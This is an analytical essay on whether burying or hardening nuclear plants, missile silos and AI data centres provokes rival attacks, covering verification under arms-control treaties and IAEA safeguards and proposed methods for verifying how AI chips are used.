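*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) reconstructs the American debate over China's nuclear program from declassified documents. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, recalled him thinking aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities, because "they've only got a couple". Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge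 Bundy, later dismissed such remarks as just talk.

American officials made contingency plans for air attacks on China's nuclear program and discussed commando raids with Taiwan. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes an April 1963 study in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered options from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on China's weapons plants. The Chiefs thought joint action with the Soviet Union would work best, but admitted that even force might not make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, turned the Americans down.

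Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear programme. He thought a Chinese bomb would not change the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries, because the United States could do far more damage to China than China could do in return, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He expected small border wars and Chinese support for revolutionaries, much as before. A State Department study of October 1963 did find that the bomb would have direct military value for China, as a deterrent against attack on its territory, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive. In 1964 Johnson added that the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme, that China could rebuild it, and that the political damage from an attack would last.

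He was right to doubt that a raid would have found everything. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium for its first bomb, and were surprised when fallout from the test on 16 October 1964 showed that it had used highly enriched uranium. Two years before the test, the CIA had not yet understood that the big plant at Lanzhou was built to enrich uranium. A raid on the suspected plutonium works might have left China's first bomb almost on schedule.

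Johnson's study influenced senior officials, but less than The Diplomat's headline suggests. Bundy remained attracted to the use of force after reading it. The Soviet refusal also mattered, as did the presidential election in November 1964, during which Lyndon Johnson wanted no confrontation. In September, the president's advisers had told him they opposed an unprovoked, unilateral US attack. They let the chance to attack pass because the bomb seemed less dangerous than they had feared and an attack seemed to have serious drawbacks.

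### Buried plants in states that already had the bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949. Within months, Stalin's government decided to build a large plutonium works inside a granite mountain beside the Yenisei river in Siberia. The closed town that served it became known as Krasnoyarsk-26. Its three reactors started up between 1958 and 1964, and the last ran until 2010. The rock was meant to keep plutonium production going through a war. Americans had good reason to dislike this, but Fuhrmann's survey of attacks and near-attacks does not include the plant.

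By the time the reactors ran, destroying them would not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which already had bombs and the means to deliver them. An attack on its plutonium supply would have started a nuclear war in order to limit how many more weapons it could build. The mountain protected production, as Fordow did, but the United States had already had to learn to live with Soviet nuclear weapons.

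The early 1950s fit this explanation less well. The Soviet arsenal was small but growing fast, and some prominent Americans called for a preventive war. They wanted to stop the growth of Soviet power as a whole, and one unfinished underground plant in Siberia was a minor part of that. The United States also had no easy way to bomb a single site thousands of kilometres inside Soviet territory without starting a larger war.

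In 1967, less than three years after its first nuclear test, China also began digging a nuclear plant, Plant 816, into a hill near Fuling in the south-west. Tens of thousands of soldiers worked on a plutonium reactor that was meant to survive an American or Soviet attack. The government stopped the project in 1984, before the plant had produced anything. No rival attacked it, but this is weak evidence that rivals were calm about it, because China kept the plant secret until 2002 and it is not clear how much foreign governments knew.

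China's other plants came much closer to an attack. During a border conflict in 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities, although China had been a nuclear power for almost five years. China still had few weapons and could hardly have reached Moscow with them. Testing a bomb was evidently not enough to rule out an attack on a country that might not be able to retaliate.

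### Testing the pattern with statistics

Case studies make it easy to pick examples that suit an argument. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) tried to avoid this by collecting every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested which features of the two countries made such cases more likely. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published a version of the study in 2010.

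They found that attacks, and serious plans for them, were more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the government seeking nuclear technology was highly autocratic, and when the two had divergent foreign policy interests. All three are signs of how threatening the owner looked to its rival. Israel never bombed Algeria's nuclear plants, for instance, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb and had poor relations with Israel. Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two had never fought a major war.

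Past conflict almost certainly raises the risk, but the size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, records that other researchers reran the original data and code and got the same estimate, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The plausible range runs from roughly 0.9 to 4.8. Rerunning the same data cannot show whether Fuhrmann and Kreps missed cases that governments have kept secret.

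More surprisingly, they found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held governments back. Fuhrmann's own case histories seem to contradict this. He writes that high military costs helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that India spared Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly for fear of condemnation. The way they collected the cases may explain some of the discrepancy, because a government that plans a raid and then decides against it counts as having seriously considered one. The data are therefore better at showing what leads governments to consider an attack than what stops them from carrying it out.

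In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps used their results to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than the newspapers suggested. Iran was an autocracy, but neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Both countries attacked in 2025. By then Iran and Israel had fired missiles at each other's territory, in April and October 2024, so the condition missing in 2012 was arguably in place. The forecast failed more because Iran's relations with Israel changed than because Fuhrmann and Kreps misjudged what leads to attacks.

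### New owners and old enemies

In the peacetime cases, rivals bombed only plants in states without nuclear weapons. Osirak and al Kibar were above ground, while Natanz and Fordow were underground. Rivals did not bomb the underground plants of the Soviet Union and China. Production seems to alarm rivals most when it would give an enemy its first nuclear weapons, and much less when it would add to an arsenal that can already retaliate. Whether the state is an enemy matters, because the United States never considered bombing its allies Britain and France when they built their first bombs.

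It is much harder to find an effect of burial in these cases. Among the states in the table that had no weapons, rivals bombed two of the four exposed targets and one of the two that were wholly or partly underground. This count leaves out Pickaxe Mountain because nobody is sure what it is for. The two underground targets were Iran's and Israel's. Israel hid its plutonium separation plant beneath an ordinary-looking building at Dimona. If Egypt had carried out its 1967 plan to attack Dimona, rivals would have bombed both underground targets, and the evidence for an effect of burial would look far more convincing.

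Iran is therefore the only country that fits the usual account, in which burying a nuclear plant leads rivals to attack it, and even there the bombs fell long after the digging. Burial more clearly affected Iran's rivals once they wanted to attack. Israel needed American help, both governments argued afterwards about what they had destroyed, the uranium went missing, and Iran's next plant was deeper.

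Governments also tend to bury plants when they face hostile rivals. Iran had an enemy that had already bombed a reactor in a neighboring country, and China began Plant 816 when it was on bad terms with both superpowers. A country that expects an attack is more likely to bury its plants and more likely to be attacked, so burial and attack would be correlated even if rivals did not care about burial. There are too few cases to separate the effect of burial from the effect of hostility statistically.

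The same problem affects the comparison between states with and without weapons. The Soviet Union in the 1960s had nuclear weapons, but its size or its enormous army alone might have been enough to protect Krasnoyarsk-26. Also, the archives may still show that some government came close to bombing one of the buried plants that rivals appear to have ignored. Historians did not document Kennedy's interest in attacking China until 1988, a quarter of a century later.

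## What outsiders can count or inspect

Governments considering an attack on an enrichment plant often did not know what was inside it. American analysts did not understand China's plant at Lanzhou, and since June 2025 nobody outside Iran has been able to say where the country's most highly enriched uranium is. Silos have caused fewer such surprises. Satellites can photograph them during construction, and analysts can infer a good deal about the threat from their number and size. An enrichment hall looks the same whether it makes reactor fuel or bomb material. Some of the calm about silos may come from their being easier to assess from outside, rather than from what the concrete protects.

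### Counting silos from orbit

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their offensive nuclear weapons in May 1972 with the *Interim Agreement* (1972), usually known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Both governments promised not to start building fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July of that year. They could finish silos already under construction and replace old missiles with newer ones, but they could not convert a launcher for a light missile into one for a heavy missile.

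Satellites could check most of this. Photographs could show whether crews had widened a silo, though not the weight of a missile under a closed lid. Each side therefore promised not to increase the dimensions of its silos significantly, which the two delegations took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that no inspectors visited the silos.

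The agreement did not limit how hard a silo could be, so either government could add concrete as long as the shaft did not grow much. The American delegation said during the talks that later treaties should reduce threats to the survival of both sides' retaliatory forces, which was a reason not to restrict hardening.

The size limits were looser than they seemed. Making a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper increases its volume by 52 percent. The Soviet delegation also refused to agree on a definition of a heavy missile, so the Americans could only announce their own, which did not bind anyone else. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light missiles with the much larger SS-19, one of the two types that alarmed Washington in 1983.

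The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), which the two governments signed in 1979 but never ratified, capped the growth of a silo's internal volume at 32 percent. A shaft gains about that much if it becomes 15 percent wider and no deeper. The treaty also banned moving fixed launchers, so each side's list of the other's silos would have stayed accurate.

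Satellite photographs could still mislead. In 1973 the United States noticed new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists among the alleged breaches of SALT I. Soviet officials said that they were hardened launch control centres, and the American government accepted this after several years of watching and asking. The two governments had set up a joint commission for such questions, where the United States could raise its suspicion.

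### What the end of New START took away

A satellite cannot count the warheads on a missile in a closed silo, and the number of warheads largely determines whether an attack uses up more missiles than it destroys. START I, signed in 1991, therefore introduced regular on-site inspections. New START, signed in 2010, was the first treaty to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Inspectors arrived at short notice and chose a missile to check. The hosts could cover its warheads to protect their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them.

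New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspectors could count the warheads on a particular missile, but the inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. Relying on their own intelligence, American officials judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

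New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents pledged to talk about nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations (Reuters 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

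Both countries can still count silos by satellite, although New START no longer bars either from hiding things from the other's satellites. Warheads are harder to track. Each of the 400 American Minuteman missiles now carries one warhead, but about half have a type of re-entry vehicle that would allow three. If the Air Force used that capacity, the same 400 silos would hold about 800 warheads and look much as they do today. The work would take a lot of time and money, so Russia would probably learn of it from other signs, but it probably wouldn't learn how far the work had gone.

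The Federation of American Scientists thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases soon. One of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton propose that governments agree to make launchers and bombers easier to count by satellite. This would restore roughly the kind of verification SALT I offered. It would help only partly with China's new silo fields, because satellites can count 320 silo lids but can't show how many have missiles under them.

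### Why inspectors have to go inside an enrichment plant

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA, along with the plants that handle it. The checks on these declarations are called safeguards. The operator of an enrichment plant reports how much uranium came in, how much left and how far the centrifuges enriched it. Inspectors weigh the cylinders, take samples, compare the plant with its drawings, and install cameras and seals. The accounts should stop balancing if the operator diverts uranium to make a bomb, and inspectors should be able to tell from the samples if it reconnects the centrifuges to enrich further.

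These checks work only at places the inspectors know about. The Additional Protocol, an extra agreement, lets them visit a wider range of sites. Iran applied it provisionally for some years but stopped in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) states that without the protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

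Iran and the IAEA also disagree about when a country must declare a new plant. Under the original rule, Code 3.1, a country normally had to submit design information at least 180 days before the plant first received nuclear material. Under the modified rule, it must do so as soon as it decides to build. Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003, renounced it in 2007, and relied on the old one to argue that it had disclosed Fordow in time. It stopped applying the modified rule again in 2021. The IAEA says the rule still binds Iran, and that Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities under a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not follow it.

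Under the old rule, a government could legally spend years digging a tunnel and installing centrifuges, then report the plant six months before starting it. By then, the rock would already protect the centrifuges from a rival's attack. Under the modified rule, the rival learns of the plant before the digging starts, and inspectors can check the halls while they are still open. But early notice also gives an attacker the plant's location when it is easiest to destroy. A government that expects to be bombed therefore has a reason to prefer the old rule even if it wants only reactor fuel.

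### Iran after the inspectors left

Inspectors were still visiting Natanz and Fordow when Israel attacked in June 2025. They had verified all but 8 kilograms of Iran's estimated stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, the most alarming part of the programme that Israel and the United States attacked. Inspection can calm a rival whose fears are exaggerated, but here it also gave Iran's rivals an accurate measure of a real danger.

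IAEA inspectors stopped work when the bombing began, and by the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them all for their safety. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged plants, as the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA 2025). Iran had done nothing to carry out the Cairo agreement at the bombed plants. It formally ended the agreement on 20 November, after the board passed a resolution calling for a full account of Iran's uranium (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

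The second war interrupted inspections again in February 2026. Since then inspectors have returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which does not enrich uranium, but not to the enrichment plants. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to the Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November four Western governments said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed plants (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran says the attacks and continuing threats have made normal safeguards legally untenable.

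Satellite photographs can show activity at a nuclear site without revealing its purpose. In March 2026, the IAEA could see damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz. It has also seen regular traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium. Newsday reported that the agency had seen activity at Natanz and Fordow too but could not confirm what the activity was for.

The hardest case is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is somewhere in the tunnels. The agency does not know its exact location or whether it holds any uranium. Iran's declaration gives little reassurance because no inspector has seen the plant.

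The IAEA has also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so it no longer knows how many Iran has. This may be more serious than losing access to any one hall, because a government can install uncounted centrifuges where nobody is watching.

### An empty tunnel in North Korea

Governments have occasionally paid to inspect a site inside a mountain. In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had found a very large excavation at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, about 40 kilometres from the country's nuclear centre at Yongbyon. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and American officials feared that it was now building a secret reactor underground.

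North Korea denied this and reportedly asked for $300 million for a visit. The United States refused to pay a fee, but in March 1999 the two governments agreed that North Korea would allow several visits and the United States would support a project to improve North Korean potato harvests. The United States also increased its food aid, officially for humanitarian reasons. Outside analysts usually estimate that about 600,000 tons of food was connected with the visits.

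An American team spent several days at the site in May 1999 and found an unfinished, empty network of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plant for separating plutonium, and that the tunnels were unsuitable for the type of reactor North Korea had built. A second team found little change a year later.

North Korea could have removed equipment in the nine months before the Americans first visited, but it could not easily have disguised the shape of the tunnels, and a reactor needs a large chamber. The tunnels' shape would have been less convincing evidence if the Americans had been looking for centrifuges, which fit into ordinary rooms. In 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern hall with about 2,000 centrifuges inside an existing building at Yongbyon. Outsiders had not identified the plant, although it stood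 above ground at one of the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world.

The earlier closing-window example gives a rough idea of what a visit is worth. With burial under way and a 30 percent suspicion that the owner wants a bomb, the rival's best choice was to attack, at an expected loss of 18. Suppose a visit would settle the question. Seven times in ten the rival would find nothing and could leave the plant alone. Three times in ten it would attack, with a loss of 25, including the chance that the attack failed. The average loss falls to 7.5, so the rival should be willing to give up as much as 10.5 for the visit, or 70 percent of what the attack itself would cost. (These numbers are illustrative, as before.)

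By that reasoning, the food was worth giving. But giving food in exchange for visits also gives a poor government a reason to dig suspicious holes, and inspectors who find an empty tunnel at one site still don't know what is at the others.

### Checking what AI chips are doing

A very large data centre is hard to hide because it needs its own power line or power station and releases almost all the electricity it uses as heat. Outsiders can use satellite photographs and electricity records to estimate how much computing a site could do, but not to tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering questions with an old one, since the same chips can often do both.

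*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments might check compliance with such agreements. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development, so they have an interest in verification being possible. Even so, they found that most of the methods would need years of research before governments could use them.

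Governments can track AI chips more reliably than they can search for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few places to start counting. Data centres are harder to find because engineers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling, a site with 5,000 chips needs 7.5 megawatts, less than a hundredth of what a gigawatt site uses. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips.

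The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. Governments could begin immediately if the owners let the inspectors in. Several servers in known places could also check a chip's location by each sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it cannot seem closer. However, if the owner extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies, another device near the server could then answer in its place.

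Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they compute. The owner could keep a record of every job and let inspectors repeat a random sample. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If an agreement bans training runs of more than 50 million chip-hours, the owner would have to falsify about 23 percent of the records to hide one. If repeating a job always exposes a false record, 20 random checks would catch at least one more than 99 times in 100. If the owner spread the run over four such sites, only about 6 percent of the records would be false, and 20 checks would miss them all about 30 percent of the time. Inspectors could run more checks, but repeating a job requires the owner's code and data, so both governments would have to trust the data centre running the checks not to leak them.

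Another proposal is to restrict the cables between chips. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while chips that run a finished model mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything else. If the outside link carried 400 kilobytes a second, it could send tens of thousands of words each second. But one correction to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about a month to send, and training needs many thousands of corrections. Engineers can compress the corrections, so the limit on training is weaker than this calculation suggests. The advantage of the proposal is that inspectors need to see the hardware but not the owner's code.

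A more ambitious idea is to put a secure processor next to each chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work, or it could control which other chips that chip connects to. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Inspectors might instead try to recognise training from a site's power use, but a government determined to cheat could probably disguise the training.

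Burying the site would affect these methods differently. The entries in the last column are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Readiness in late 2024 | Effect of burying the site |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Available now, with the owner's consent | Fewer doors to watch, but hidden rooms are harder to rule out |
| Chips that report their location | Needs better protection against tampering | Little, unless the site has no outside network connection |
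| Records and repeated jobs | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Little |
| Limits on cables | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology | Inspectors must trace cables through rock and sealed rooms |
| Secure processors beside the chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Little, once the processors are installed |

Burying a data centre hides it more from satellites than from inspectors. The best time to inspect one is during construction, when inspectors can see every hall and cable before concrete covers them. The same reasoning supports the IAEA's modified Code 3.1, which requires states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it.

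Data centre owners may object to inspection more strongly than the operators of enrichment plants do, because a careless or dishonest inspector might copy the model weights, whereas an inspector who learns how a centrifuge hall is connected does not leave with the uranium. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could help without access to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart rate both as likely to be effective, though a government running a secret military project would presumably choose staff it expected to keep quiet.

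### Hardening without hiding

Hardening makes a site difficult to destroy, and hiding makes it difficult to know about. Burial often does some of both, so it is easy to blame hardening for alarm that comes from secrecy. The sites already described show that hardening and hiding can occur separately.

| | Outsiders could see what mattered | Outsiders could not |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Minuteman silos under New START inspections; Fordow before June 2025 | The new plant at Isfahan |
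| Not hardened | Osirak | Al Kibar; the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon in 2010 |

Rivals bombed sites in both columns, so visibility does not guarantee safety. It matters most for an owner who is not seeking a bomb. In the closing-window example, a rival watching a plant go underground should attack if its suspicion is above about 18 percent. If inspections during construction reduce that suspicion from 30 percent to 10, the expected loss from waiting falls to 9.5, below the loss of 16 from attacking now. The rival should then wait, even though the finished plant will be just as hard to destroy.

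Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage for AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that this stays stable only if rivals can see into each other's AI projects and can sabotage them. They think both conditions probably hold while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. A declared and inspected bunker would stay visible to rivals but be much harder to sabotage. A secret site without hardening would be vulnerable but hidden, at least until somebody found it. A secret bunker would be both hidden and hard to sabotage, and rivals would have to guess what it was for.

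Iran has already demonstrated the weakness of relying on inspections at a buried site. Its government could shut inspectors out of Fordow within days, and the mountain would still protect the plant. A rival that accepts a hardened data centre because inspectors can go inside is therefore relying on the owner to keep letting them in after the rock has made an attack much harder.

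## What a hardened data centre would protect

How much a hardened data centre alarms a rival depends on what its chips are used for. If the site trains new models, a rival that can no longer bomb it has lost its chance to stop the next one. If the site runs an army's missile-warning software, the rival has lost a target that it would have had reason to hit only in a war. One site can do several kinds of work in the same week.

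### A model that does not exist yet

Training resembles enrichment because the owner does not yet have the product. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a rival might fear a very capable AI system that could find missile submarines at sea, locate every truck that carries a nuclear missile, or run a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliation. Any of these would undo the second strike that silos protect, and they call the result a strategic monopoly. A cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure but left its nuclear weapons usable would give its owner a smaller advantage, which they call subnuclear dominance.

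Training runs also pose a danger that an enrichment plant hardly does. The owner might lose control of the system it is building, which would harm its rivals too. A rival could therefore want to stop the run even if it completely trusted the owner's intentions. A believable promise of restraint would solve the commitment problem over uranium, but only part of the problem over AI training.

Most training runs do not threaten to shift power enough to give a rival reason to attack. In the example from Powell's account of preventive war, a country had reason to attack only if it expected its odds of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. Companies release new AI models every few months, and nothing suggests that any release so far has moved the odds of winning a great-power war that far. A rival that expects to stay six months behind loses nothing by leaving the other side's training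 sites alone. It has reason to worry if the gap is growing or if it expects a particular run to produce a jump in capability.

Nobody knows whether AI will bring a sudden jump in military power. A Modern War Institute essay on superintelligence and nuclear deterrence describes two possibilities. In the first, the country that builds a superintelligent system first might gain a weapon that gets past every cyber defence and disables the enemy's command systems. In the second, AI spreads over years or decades, as electricity and the internet did. A country's ability to absorb such technologies has often mattered more than its ability to invent them. In that case, a large training site would be more like a big steelworks than like Fordow, and rivals would have time to respond.

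A rival may also be unable to tell when the dangerous moment has come. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test within days, yet some officials in Washington still doubted there had been a test. The essay points out that the first superintelligent system is unlikely to leave such a trace. A rival would have to act on an estimate, and the closing-window example shows how little suspicion is enough for an attack when the chance is about to disappear.

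### Copies of a finished model

A finished model is easy to save from bombs. If it has a trillion weights, at one byte each, it takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive that an engineer can put in a pocket. Over a link that carries ten gigabits a second, a copy reaches another city in about 13 minutes. (The numbers here and in the later examples are illustrative.)

An attacker can therefore prevent the model from being created only until the training run ends, whether or not the data centre is hardened. In the closing-window example, burial cut an attack's chance of success from 90 percent to 20 percent. At an exposed training site, that chance would fall at least as far once the owner copied the finished weights elsewhere.

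Burying a data centre brings forward a rival's deadline for attacking it. The rival can bomb an exposed site until the last day of a training run, but a buried one only until its cover is thick enough to withstand the bombs. That may be long before the run begins, when the rival knows least about what the owner will train.

A training run can resume elsewhere after its data centre is bombed if the owner has kept a copy of its progress at another site. Engineers regularly save the half-trained weights in checkpoints, in case a machine fails, and they can send those files elsewhere. Suppose a run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and a rival destroys the site on day 60. If the owner has the previous day's checkpoint in another city, it has lost a day's work and 100,000 chips. With another 100,000 chips it could finish in about a month, but with only 10,000 it would need about ten. The attack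 would therefore mostly delay the owner, and hardening the site would mostly protect the owner's head start.

Using the weights requires chips, though running a model takes far fewer than training it did. If a chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, five can hold the terabyte of weights, and a server with eight has memory left for the computation. A thousand copies of the model would need 8,000 chips and, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about 12 megawatts. The 100,000 chips in the training example would draw 150 megawatts.

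Every extra copy also gives thieves another chance. Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying any one site, and a thief has a 5 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site. An owner with a single site has a 10 percent chance of still having the weights after an attack. With ten sites, all attacked, that chance rises to about 65 percent, but the yearly risk of theft rises from 5 percent to about 40 percent. An owner who fears both might prefer to keep a few copies in vaults under rock. A vault for some drives needs almost no space or power. A rival would struggle to find it and would have little reason to mind it, because it protects a model that already exists.

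### Models a government already uses

Inference can be part of what strategists call a force in being, meaning forces that a government could use today. Armed forces can use trained models to sort satellite pictures, warn of an attack or find intruders in their networks. The Modern War Institute essay cites an estimate that the American network for commanding nuclear forces comprises more than 250 separate systems, with varying degrees of automation. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that AI would serve "improved situational awareness and timely response". Washington and Beijing have both promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so models would only advise and warn, but a government can come to depend heavily on them.

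If an AI system that commanders cannot do without runs in one exposed building, that building is worth attacking at the very start of a war. Governments buried command posts for that reason, and such a data centre belongs in the same category.

In Schelling's model, the more a side would gain from a surprise attack, the less it has to suspect its rival of planning one before striking first becomes the better choice. Suppose the gain is 0.3 if the victim's warning system would survive the first blow, and 0.6 if one missile could disable it. The level of suspicion at which striking first becomes the better choice is 70 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second. Hardening the building that houses the warning system raises this threshold again, which makes the rival safer as well.

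This reasoning holds for a model that warns its owner of an attack, but not for one that finds the rival's submarines and missile trucks, which would help with a first strike much as accurate guidance did for the SS-18. Burying the data centre would protect either model, and nobody outside could tell which one the chips were running. According to the Modern War Institute essay, AI is likely to help the side that hides as well as the side that searches, for instance by faking satellite images or steering underwater drones that mimic a missile submarine, so any lead in finding missiles might be short. Cyber defence is harder still to classify, since a model that finds weaknesses in its owner's software can also find them in a rival's.

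### When finished models do research

Companies now use finished models to help make the next ones, so a rival still has reason to worry about a site that does no training. Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026). The company had put the share at under 1 percent in February 2026. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor" (Fortune, 2026). An agent is a model that carries out tasks of many steps on its own.

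Both figures are self-reported and difficult to interpret. Anthropic had its own models rate how much of the work Claude led. OpenAI's figure measures how much work researchers hand to agents, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading it as the number of researchers agents could replace. The answer also depends on what a company counts. Anthropic says Claude writes 80 percent of its code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), but writing code is only one part of research.

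OpenAI also says that, by its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. This work uses a lot of inference. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

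METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has done the closest thing to an outside check. Anthropic gave it internal data and let it interview staff between August and October 2026. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

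Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold.

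OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives automation less credit, attributing his company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and to computing power, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He and METR may both be right, since they describe different companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the current evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A foreign government judging what a buried site contributes to research would rely on much the same releases, plus any intelligence its spies could gather.

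Even a modest speed-up matters to a rival, because a developer that moves 1.9 times as fast as its competitor adds nearly eleven months to its lead every year. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an extreme case, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at perhaps 100 times human pace. At eight chips a copy, that would take 80,000 chips running a finished model. The copies would need more chips for their experiments, but a ban on large training runs would not affect those 80,000.

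Some people who build or study these systems already treat research inference as part of production. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) counts "inference for research" alongside training in describing sites that develop frontier models. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Such a delay would have little purpose if a finished model could not speed up work on the next.

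In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants laws that limit the speed of this kind of self-improvement. But he writes in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official reading that might not be reassured by a two-week wait.

An inference site's breakout time, the time its owner would need to complete a dangerous training run there, depends on the number of chips, provided that the cables between them are fast enough. Suppose such a run needs 50 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips would finish it in about three weeks, and one with 8,000 chips in about eight and a half months, even if both had only answered questions until then. The owner's honesty and past use of the site don't change these times.

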